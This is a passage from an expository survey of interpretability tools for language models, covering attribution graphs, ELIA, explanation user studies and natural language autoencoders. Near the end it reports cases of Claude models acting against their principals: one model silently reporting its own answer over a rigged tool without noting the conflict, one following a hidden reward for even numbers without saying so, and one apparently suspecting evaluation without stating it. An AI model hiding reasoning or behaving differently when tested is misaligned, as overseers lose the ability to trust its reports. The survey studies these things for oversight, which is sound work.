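The short routes that raise the replacement score may also be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders had a route through seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read. But in the per-layer graph, "Copenhagen" features also activated a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other through the layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works that way, the cross-layer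 graph is unfaithful because it leaves out this interaction.

Training can favour such shortcuts. For example, a model might compute "Texas" from "Dallas" in an early layer and "Austin" from "Texas" in a later one. A transcoder could imitate this with two features, one at each layer, or with a single early feature that responds to "Dallas", adds "Texas" at the early layer and adds "Austin" directly at the later one. Both versions reproduce the two MLP outputs perfectly on this prompt.

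The penalty on a feature's activity depends on the length of everything the feature adds, treated as a single vector. If each contribution has a length of 1, two separate features have a total penalty of roughly 1 + 1 = 2. The single feature that makes both contributions has a penalty of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, so training favors it. The resulting graph would have an arrow straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", even though the model works out the state first.

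In the real Dallas graph, the "Texas" step did appear, and swapping it changed the answer. An intermediate step that passes this test is well supported. But a cross-layer graph that shows no intermediate step is poor evidence that the model didn't take one. Users can compare it with a graph from per-layer transcoders. According to Neuronpedia, Circuit Tracer first came with per-layer transcoders and later added support for cross-layer ones.

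### Probe prompting: grouping features by rule

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) says that an experienced researcher may need about two hours to interpret one graph, and presents a method that groups the graph's features automatically. A language model first writes a few variations of the original prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method then records where in these sentences each feature is most active, and uses fixed rules to give the feature a role and a name.

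One feature seemed to respond to "is" in the Dallas prompt. In the variations, it was also active on "the" and "as". These words all came shortly before "capital", so the program named the feature "Say (capital)". Top-activating texts from a general collection might not have made this role clear.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups with 44,596 interventions on Gemma 2 2B. Typically, they suppressed the features for one state and its capital, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model gave the second state's capital. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let attention respond to the changes. They compared the results with those from intervening on the same number of random features in the same layers.

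| Question about | Swaps that worked, grouped features (%) | Swaps that worked, random features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8 | 0.7 |
| Authors of books | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Founders of companies | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| Painters | 18.9 | 1.1 |

Amplifying the graph's most influential features, regardless of group, worked for only 4.2 per cent of the capitals and 4.4 per cent of the authors. So the groups contain information beyond how influential each feature is, at least for the first three kinds of question.

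They also compared the automatic groups with hand-made ones, which were available only for the graph about Dallas. Starting from each of the 49 other states, they tried to make the model answer "Austin". This worked 40 times with the automatic groups and 38 times with the hand-made ones. The comparison is weaker than it appears, because the automatic method chose the features to suppress in both cases.

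These swaps are better evidence for some labels than for others. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and answer features, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the pair as a success if any combination worked. They treated the random features the same way, so the comparison is fair. But amplifying features that promote "Austin" can make the model write "Austin" even if the "Texas" group has the wrong label. Only the swaps that changed the state features alone test the middle step.

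### ADAG: descriptions from causes and effects

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the written descriptions as well. Like Query Lens, it argues that the usual evidence for a label is incomplete, in this case because it leaves out a feature's links to distant parts of the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to account for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers.

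ADAG instead gives each neuron a profile that estimates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. Both estimates multiply an activation by a gradient, like one of the scores in Sequence Salience. ADAG groups neurons with similar profiles, although a person still chooses the number of groups. A language model writes several descriptions of each group, and another model tries to predict the profile from each description. ADAG keeps the description that led to the most accurate predictions.

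On questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues compared these automatic descriptions with human labels for eight groups, scoring both by the correlation between predicted and actual profiles. For inputs, the automatic descriptions and human labels scored about the same (0.774 and 0.779). For outputs, the automatic descriptions scored higher (0.812 against 0.648). They had an advantage, though, because ADAG chooses its descriptions by the same score. Descriptions that predict the gradient-based profiles well can also misrepresent the model if the profiles do.

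The team also used ADAG to study prompts that get Llama to give harmful medical advice. They found that adjusting certain groups of neurons changed this behaviour, which is more direct evidence that those neurons help cause it. ELIA also generates explanations of attribution graphs automatically, but is designed for readers without a technical background.

### Neurons again, and a change of priorities

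ADAG avoids part of the replacement problem by using the model's own neurons as nodes instead of transcoder features, so it needs no error nodes to make up for imperfect imitations. But it still treats attention weights and other non-linear steps as fixed when it calculates influence, so its graphs can also fail to show why the model attended to a particular word.

Other researchers have recently questioned whether learned features are necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. Cammarata presents the broader claim as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, diagrams like those of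 the LM Transparency Tool would be readable without a second model, but their labels and arrows would still need testing.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had long been to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had turned to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, and to describing what models do at other levels of detail. The reasons include that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that the team increasingly has to investigate specific cases of bad behaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for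 Interpretability*. A full account of a model's computation would settle what the error nodes contain, but producing one is no longer either team's main goal. These changes of plan don't show that a given attribution graph is wrong.

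## ELIA: plain-language write-ups of technical results, and what users take from them

Heat maps and attribution graphs are hard to read without training. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, February 2026) presents a web application that adds a written description to each chart. ELIA is designed for people such as policymakers and subject experts, and it analyses the open model OLMo 2 7B. A larger language model that can process images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes the descriptions from a picture of the chart and an automatic summary of its main numbers.

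ELIA has three pages. The attribution page scores the input tokens using gradients (labeled "saliency"), integrated gradients, or occlusion, which hides a token and measures the change in the output. The circuit page draws a graph of features from a cross-layer transcoder.

The function-vector page estimates what kind of task a prompt resembles. ELIA has 120 categories, such as naming capitals or translating into German, with five example prompts for each. For each category, it averages the examples' last-layer activations at the last token. It then calculates the cosine similarity between each average and the activation for the user's prompt, and plots the prompt among the categories in three dimensions.

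Eidt and Feldhus demonstrate ELIA's pages on the prompt "The capital of France is". "France" gets the highest saliency score, the prompt has a high similarity score for the "country capitals" category, and the graph contains features with labels such as "geographical knowledge". The similarity score is weaker evidence than it looks, because this prompt is one of the five examples used to compute the "country capitals" average.

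The transcoder is also small, with 512 features per layer and 1,500 training steps, so its graphs may be rough. But on a set of sample prompts, removing the features and paths it identified changed the output probability much more than removing random ones. This is good evidence that the graphs show parts that affect the output, though it doesn't test whether their labels are accurate.

### How the checker works

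After Qwen writes a description, ELIA prompts it again to split the text into separate claims. A program compares each numerical claim with the data behind the chart. To check a claim that layer 12 had the highest activation, for example, the program looks up the values. For looser claims, such as "early layers handle syntax", ELIA prompts Qwen a third time to judge whether the claim is plausible given the data. The user sees a verdict and the supporting evidence for each claim.

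| Page | Subject of the description | Claims verified | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Saliency | 59 of 68 | 86.8 |
| Attribution | Integrated gradients | 56 of 61 | 91.8 |
| Attribution | Occlusion | 66 of 75 | 88.0 |
| Function vectors | Position in the plot | 23 of 24 | 95.8 |
| Function vectors | Broad types of task | 47 of 47 | 100.0 |
| Function vectors | Categories | 44 of 48 | 91.7 |
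| Function vectors | Change across layers | 36 of 36 | 100.0 |
| Circuits | Whole graph | 45 of 46 | 97.8 |
| Circuits | Subnetworks | 132 of 137 | 96.4 |
| Circuits | Single features | 120 of 125 | 96.0 |

Altogether, 628 of 667 claims (94 per cent) passed. About 11 per cent failed on the attribution page, compared with 3 or 4 per cent on the other two pages. Eleven of the 308 circuit claims failed, although Eidt and Feldhus describe the circuit scores as "uniformly perfect".

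Qwen writes the text, extracts the claims and judges some of them, so it may approve its own mistakes. To limit this, Eidt and Feldhus gave it strict rules and removed the randomness from its verdicts, which makes them repeatable but not necessarily correct.

ELIA's published examples show that its checker can verify claims the evidence only partly supports. In one description, Qwen wrote that the token "of" had considerable influence, especially in connecting "capital" to "France", and that this ensured the answer "Paris". The checker verified the whole claim because the token's average score was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. The score supports "considerable influence", but a heat map of this kind does not show that one token connected two others.

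On the circuit page, the checker approved a claim that early layers encode the basic elements of the text, citing "a well-established general principle". That reason would also apply to a model with random weights. The checker also approved the claim that high activations suggest strong confidence, on the grounds that late layers generally bring information together. The probability OLMo gave to "Paris" would have been a better test of that claim.

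A claim about a feature can similarly pass the check when the feature's label is wrong. The checker confirmed that a feature for "country capitals" was active in layer 4 by matching those words to the feature's label, which Qwen had also written.

### True of the chart, false of the model

The faithfulness percentages in Eidt and Feldhus's table measure whether the text matches the data behind the chart. They don't measure whether the chart matches the model's computation, so a description can score well and still be wrong about the model.

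In the toy model of film reviews, for example, occlusion gives both "dull" and "tedious" a score of zero, because either word alone is enough to produce the verdict. A writer could describe this result in three ways.

| Description | Matches the chart? | True of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| "Neither 'dull' nor 'tedious' influenced the verdict." | Yes | No |
| "The verdict depended on 'dull' and 'tedious'." | No | Yes |
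| "Hiding either word alone did not change the verdict." | Yes | Yes |

A checker that compares text with scores would approve the first description and reject the second. The third is safe because it describes the measurement without drawing a conclusion about influence. A description of a circuit can also match the graph but be wrong about the model. If a transcoder has merged two steps into one, "the model goes straight from Dallas to Austin" matches the graph even though the model takes two steps.

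The two error rates therefore need separate tests. Suppose a checker approves 90 of 100 claims as matching the chart. If 60 of those 90 are true of the model, along with 3 of the 10 rejected claims, then only 63 per cent of the claims are true of the model, although 90 per cent match the chart. Even if every claim matched the chart, only about 67 per cent would be true of the model, assuming the chart stayed as reliable as before.

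Measuring the second figure requires intervening on the model. ELIA's removal experiments are a start, but they test groups of features rather than the claims in a description. For the attribution page, Huang and Chan found little evidence in their tests that gradient scores identify the few most important words better than chance. The heat maps may therefore mislead readers more often than Qwen's mistakes in describing them do.

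### ELIA's own user study

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, most of them with little or moderate experience of language models. The students spent about an hour with all three pages, rated them, and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. Novices got 95 per cent right, intermediate users 98 per cent and experts 100 per cent. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the written explanations helped close the gap between novices and experts.

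The study can't support that conclusion, because nobody used the charts without the descriptions. The questions may have been easy, since the gap between novices and experts was less than half a question out of nine. With 18 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant. In interviews, the students said they often relied on the person running the session for context, which could also have raised the scores.

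The ratings show what people like. Students preferred the function-vector and circuit pages to the attribution page. They gave the heat map a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use and the three-dimensional plot a median of 5 for clarity. The plot achieves this clarity by reducing an activation of thousands of numbers to three, which discards most of the information.

### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

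Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) found in *Interpreting Interpretability* that experts can also misread explanations. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then watched eleven others each use one of two explanation tools to examine a model that predicted income from census data. One tool was SHAP, which estimates how much each item of data contributed to a prediction. The other displayed a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each item, so the tool's charts show the model's actual parts.

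The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10 per cent of high earners to 38, and the charts showed a spike at that age, accurately reflecting an error in the model. Only four of the eleven participants questioned the spike. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

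Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the names rearranged so that the least important items appeared most important. This lowered people's confidence in the model, but made no significant difference to how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for use. For each type of chart, at most 5.6 per cent could accurately describe what the score axis meant. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use.

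### Explanations that answer questions

A chat assistant might help people who can't read a chart. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people and ten loan applications. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) Participants judged each application alone, and could change their answer after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Five groups of about 61 got different kinds of explanation, all of them explaining a conventional prediction model rather than a language model.

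In the table, "took good advice" is how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct one. "Resisted bad advice" is how often people whose first answer was right kept it when the AI was wrong.

| Explanation | Agreed with the AI | Took good advice | Resisted bad advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Dashboard of charts | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
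| Scripted chat | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Chat with a language model | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more. People who used the scripted chat were significantly better at taking good advice than people who got no explanation. But all four explanation groups were much worse at resisting bad advice, especially the language-model group. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

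According to the paper's abstract, conversation can improve understanding compared with the dashboard, but the main tests found no significant improvement. On the only objective measure, the language-model group did significantly worse than the other three explanation groups. That measure compared the three items people considered most important with SHAP's ranking, so it tested agreement with an explanation method rather than knowledge of the model.

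*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) also measured people's behavior rather than their reported trust. It tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. Explanations that gave a range of values significantly increased reliance on the AI compared with no explanation, but single-value explanations did not. When the researchers hid key information about the case, the effect disappeared, and all groups followed the AI most of the time.

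*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for chat. The researchers trained an assistant to answer questions about heat maps and similar explanations of image classifiers, then divided 60 people into three equal groups. One group talked to this assistant, another talked to the model it was built from, and the third read written material. People who used the trained assistant understood the explanations better, trusted them more, and were better at choosing the best classifier from explanations alone. The last result is the most useful because the task had a right answer, whereas more trust is an improvement only if the explanations are reliable.

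The benefit of a chat assistant may depend on what it replaces. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a chat assistant with a fixed list of questions and answers. The 42 participants studied charts of a model that predicted bicycle rentals, then made predictions without the assistant or the list. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so that it made visible errors, such as predicting more rentals in high wind.

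The chat group answered 50 per cent of questions about the model correctly and identified 34 per cent of its weak spots, compared with 47 and 31 per cent for the other group. Neither difference was significant, but both groups did better than guessing, which would have given 20 per cent on the questions and 17 per cent on the weak spots. Both groups also predicted rentals better than the model, with an average error of 99 bicycles against 121. Common sense about cycling may explain part of that, and the study had no unaided group for comparison. The model was additive, like Kaur and colleagues' GAM, so the charts were faithful by design, but people still got about half of the questions wrong.

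### PatchLens: letting beginners intervene

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets people without AI training test a language model's internal states. The tool displays a logit-lens readout for each token and layer, and users can drag an activation from one prompt into another. In one example, moving an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". This gives users evidence that the answer depended on that activation, which a written description of the readout can't provide.

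Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 people to PatchLens (32) or Transformer Explainer (29), an interactive guide to how transformers work. They summarise an earlier study in which people answered conceptual questions better with Transformer Explainer than with blog posts and videos. PatchLens users got 7.44 of 13 knowledge questions right on average, and Transformer Explainer users got 8.66. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so the result is inconclusive. The questions covered only material that both tools could teach, so they didn't test whether people had learned to interpret an intervention.

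PatchLens users reported less mental effort than Transformer Explainer users, with a median of 7 out of 10 against 8. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. PatchLens users also rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 against 3.30, even though they answered fewer questions correctly. Within each group, people who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 for PatchLens and 0.52 for Transformer Explainer.

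## Natural language autoencoders: internal states described in sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) generates descriptions from a model's activations, rather than from a chart as ELIA does. One language model receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it, and a second model tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as a way of turning Claude's "thoughts" into text.

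Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it. The compressed form is English text instead of a list of features, so nobody has to label it afterwards.

### From an activation to text and back

Both models start as copies of the model under study, called the target. The verbaliser, which writes the text, starts as a full copy. Its prompt contains one placeholder token and an instruction to describe an activation. The program replaces the placeholder's list of numbers with the activation, so the activation enters the verbaliser where a word normally would. The verbaliser picks its tokens with some randomness, so the same activation can produce different texts.

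The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. It reads the text inside a fixed prompt. A learned matrix and a constant list then convert its activation at the last token into an estimate, *ĥ*, of the original activation *h*. With every activation rescaled to length 1, the loss is

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

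As with a sparse autoencoder, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation. If that error is 0.8 and the NLA's loss is 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8, or 0.7. Neither the loss nor the FVE measures whether the NLA's sentences are true, because both only compare reconstructed activations with the originals.

### Claude's guesses and the training that follows

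Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 many text snippets cut off at random points. They asked it for the four or five features that matter most for predicting what comes next, and told it to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's summary from the snippet's last activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This training typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

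Claude had access to the snippets but not the activations. At this stage, the verbaliser has learned to imitate Claude's guesses about another model's internal states, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to good reconstructions. In the version for open models, each step works as follows:

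1. The verbaliser writes several texts for the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each text into an estimate, and the text earns a reward of −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².
3. Training makes the texts with higher rewards more likely, and also adjusts the reconstructor to make better estimates from the new texts.

When *h* and *ĥ* both have length 1, the squared error is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. A text that leads to a similarity of 0.9 has an error of 0.2, and one that leads to 0.8 has an error of 0.4. The first text earns the higher reward even if it contains more false statements.

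Another penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned from Claude's summaries. In early runs without those summaries, some verbalisers produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

### The Neuronpedia page

Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is a web page where visitors can use two of these NLAs, one for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B and one for layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B. Visitors chat with the model or load a prepared example, such as planning a rhyme or keeping a secret word. They then select tokens to see what the verbaliser writes about each one. The page includes a warning that the explanations can be wrong.

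Users can also edit the conversation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) change "cat" to "dog" in one of the model's replies and ask for an explanation of the new token. Comparing the two explanations shows whether they change with the input, but not whether the model uses what they mention.

Each explanation covers one token at one layer and can be about 500 tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this makes it impractical to explain every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

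### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

The best evidence for NLAs comes from experiments that use their explanations to change what the model does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA explanation at the line break already mentions a rabbit several times.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ, between the two estimates. They then added it to the model's activation at the line break:

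*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When α, the strength of the change, was 0.5 or higher, "rabbit" disappeared from the line endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The change succeeded in only about half of the trials, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

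The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so Δ might have just made the model more likely to write about mice. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token of the formula and added the resulting difference to the activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind.

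This is better evidence because the edit changed how the text described even numbers without adding a word for the model to repeat. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### A rigged calculator and an unexpected reply in Russian

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared explanations with evidence from other methods. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's.

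An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features influence one another, supported the account of an early calculation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's result. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy without having planned to deceive, but the graph doesn't test the reference to deception.

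In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian well before the message mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". These results led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They could check this without the NLA, and they found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.

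Explanations also become more informative during training. The team used five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain, and scores rose for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one test, about properties of the text, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A model given the full text would probably do well on all five, so these tests mainly measure how much information about the input the explanations retain.

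More training doesn't always make NLA explanations more informative. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. Every score improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less informative about when a book was written and which technique the model might have used on a maths problem. These details may help reconstruction less than other things the verbaliser can write in the same space.

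### Why accurate reconstruction allows false sentences

The reward applies to the whole explanation. A false sentence doesn't lower the reward if the reconstructor ignores it, and can raise it if it brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on a passage about Korean historical records. The explanation named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Given this title, the reconstructor will still produce an activation for text about Korean history.

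Conversely, a true and informative statement can earn no reward. Lek, Xia and colleagues show this in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) with an activation of two numbers that is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The reconstructor must output a vector of length 1.

| Explanation | Directions still possible | Smallest average error |
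|---|---|---|
| None | right, left, up, down | 2 |
| "It is horizontal" | right, left | 2 |
| "It points right" | right | 0 |

The explanation "It is horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but it does not lower the average squared error of any output the reconstructor could give. If the reconstructor outputs "right", the error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. If it outputs "up", the error is 2 in both cases.

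In general, the smallest average error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Adding a statement that rules out some activations without changing μ therefore can't lower this minimum. Real activations rarely cancel this neatly, but the formula applies to any NLA trained this way.

### Counting false claims

Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each explanation into claims and checked them against the source text, leaving out predictions about later text and claims about the hidden computation of the model being explained. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which the judge used only the explanation to try to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

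| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) | Share of the explanation they take up (%) | Correct continuation chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6 | 74.8 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 67.5 | 96.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3 | 55.4 | 98.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4 | 56.9 | 99.0 |

Over three quarters of the claims failed for every model, including the two on Neuronpedia. Yet the explanations nearly always contained enough information to identify the continuation. One source text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation for Qwen correctly conveys that someone's real name is coming, but gives it as "Kristopher Ellis" and then "Tracy Ellzell".

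Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for three models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased with the FVE. The correlation between the FVE and an index combining the two was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, an open Swiss model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training on Claude models. Neither result is evidence that better reconstruction will remove the false claims.

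An earlier study, which Lek and colleagues cite, tested how much the starting summaries matter. The researchers trained one NLA for Qwen2.5 7B in the usual way and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. They called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the input text. Although 99.3 per cent of the second NLA's claims were implausible, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 per cent before reinforcement learning to 7.6 per cent after.

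The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which partly explains the result. When the researchers trained an NLA only on the closing paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the last token, its FVE reached 0.67. So a small amount of correct information can produce a good reconstruction, even when false detail surrounds it.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured this claim by claim on the released Qwen NLA. A language model replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative, leaving the rest of the explanation unchanged. Dingeto then measured how much each replacement lowered the reconstruction score, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2 per cent of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05. The share was 1.6 per cent with a threshold of 0.10 and 4.2 per cent with a threshold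 of 0.02.

Dingeto treats the 2 per cent as a lower bound because, in a check, the test detected only 28 per cent of topics known to be present in the activation. This may be partly because explanations repeat themselves. If an explanation mentions a fact twice, changing one mention may have little effect, just as deleting "dull" had no effect while "tedious" was still in the review.

Dingeto also altered whole explanations. The original texts scored 0.84, paraphrases 0.75, and texts with masked content words 0.04. The reconstructor evidently depends on the text's general meaning, not its exact wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so there is little sign of a hidden code in the wording.

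### Flow-NLA and a reward for true claims

Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which changes the reconstructor's task to removing random noise from a copy of the activation, using the explanation to help. The verbaliser earns more reward when its text makes this easier, measured over many noise levels.

In the four-direction example, suppose the true activation points right and the noisy copy is at (0.55, 0.5), between right and up. With the amount of noise Lek and colleagues use in this illustration, the copy alone gives a probability of about 51 per cent for right and 44 per cent for up. Adding "it is horizontal" rules out up and raises the probability of right to more than 95 per cent, so the statement now receives a reward, which it did not before.

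| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims: standard NLA (%) | Unsupported or contradicted claims: Flow-NLA (%) | Correct answers about the text: standard NLA (%) | Correct answers about the text: Flow-NLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

Flow-NLA makes fewer unsupported claims for all three models and keeps about as much useful information. But even in its best result, three in five claims are unsupported. Its reward still depends on predicting the activation, so a false statement that improves the prediction can increase the reward.

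During the last 50 steps of training, Bazzani and Mossing directly rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, using a language model to check them against the source text. This made the claims substantially more accurate and did little harm on most other tests. When they used the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. This kind of reward works only for claims that a judge can check against the text, so it gives no direct assurance that claims about the model's reasoning are true.

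### Themes, details and repetition

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported the false claims themselves. On Opus 4.6, the text supported 64 per cent of claims about its theme, 28 per cent of claims about named people or things, and 24 per cent of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the text, so the researchers recommend reading explanations for their themes. Anthropic gives the same advice in its announcement and adds that its researchers try to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

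The team generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim in the final token's explanation was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the explanations for earlier tokens. Recurrence is therefore a reasonable way to choose which claims to investigate. But ten matching explanations are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be, because one verbaliser writes them all and neighbouring activations contain much of the same information.

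The reconstructor might also help check claims. Deleting true claims raised the reconstruction error more on average than deleting false ones, but the results varied too much to show whether any particular claim was true.

Even for themes, about one claim in three lacked support in the text. All of these figures concern claims about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the figures don't carry over to claims about what the model is thinking, which interest auditors most.

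### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can't support claims about the model's thinking even in principle. They imagine an explanation with two claims, that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose, need not change the reconstruction score.

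The second part can affect the score if its words move the reconstruction, but the score then depends on the direction in which they move it, not on whether they are true. Šekrst and Geld interpret the rabbit and reward experiments in the same way. Changing "reward" to "penalty" produces a different activation, and the model responds to it, perhaps as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers carry a penalty. This shows that the state affects the choice of number, but not whether the state is a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

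The same question arises in the use Anthropic emphasises most, which is finding out whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Explanations for Opus 4.6 suggested this suspicion in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was much lower in ordinary use, and it fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but a state that represents artificial wording or a benchmark's format would produce the same pattern.

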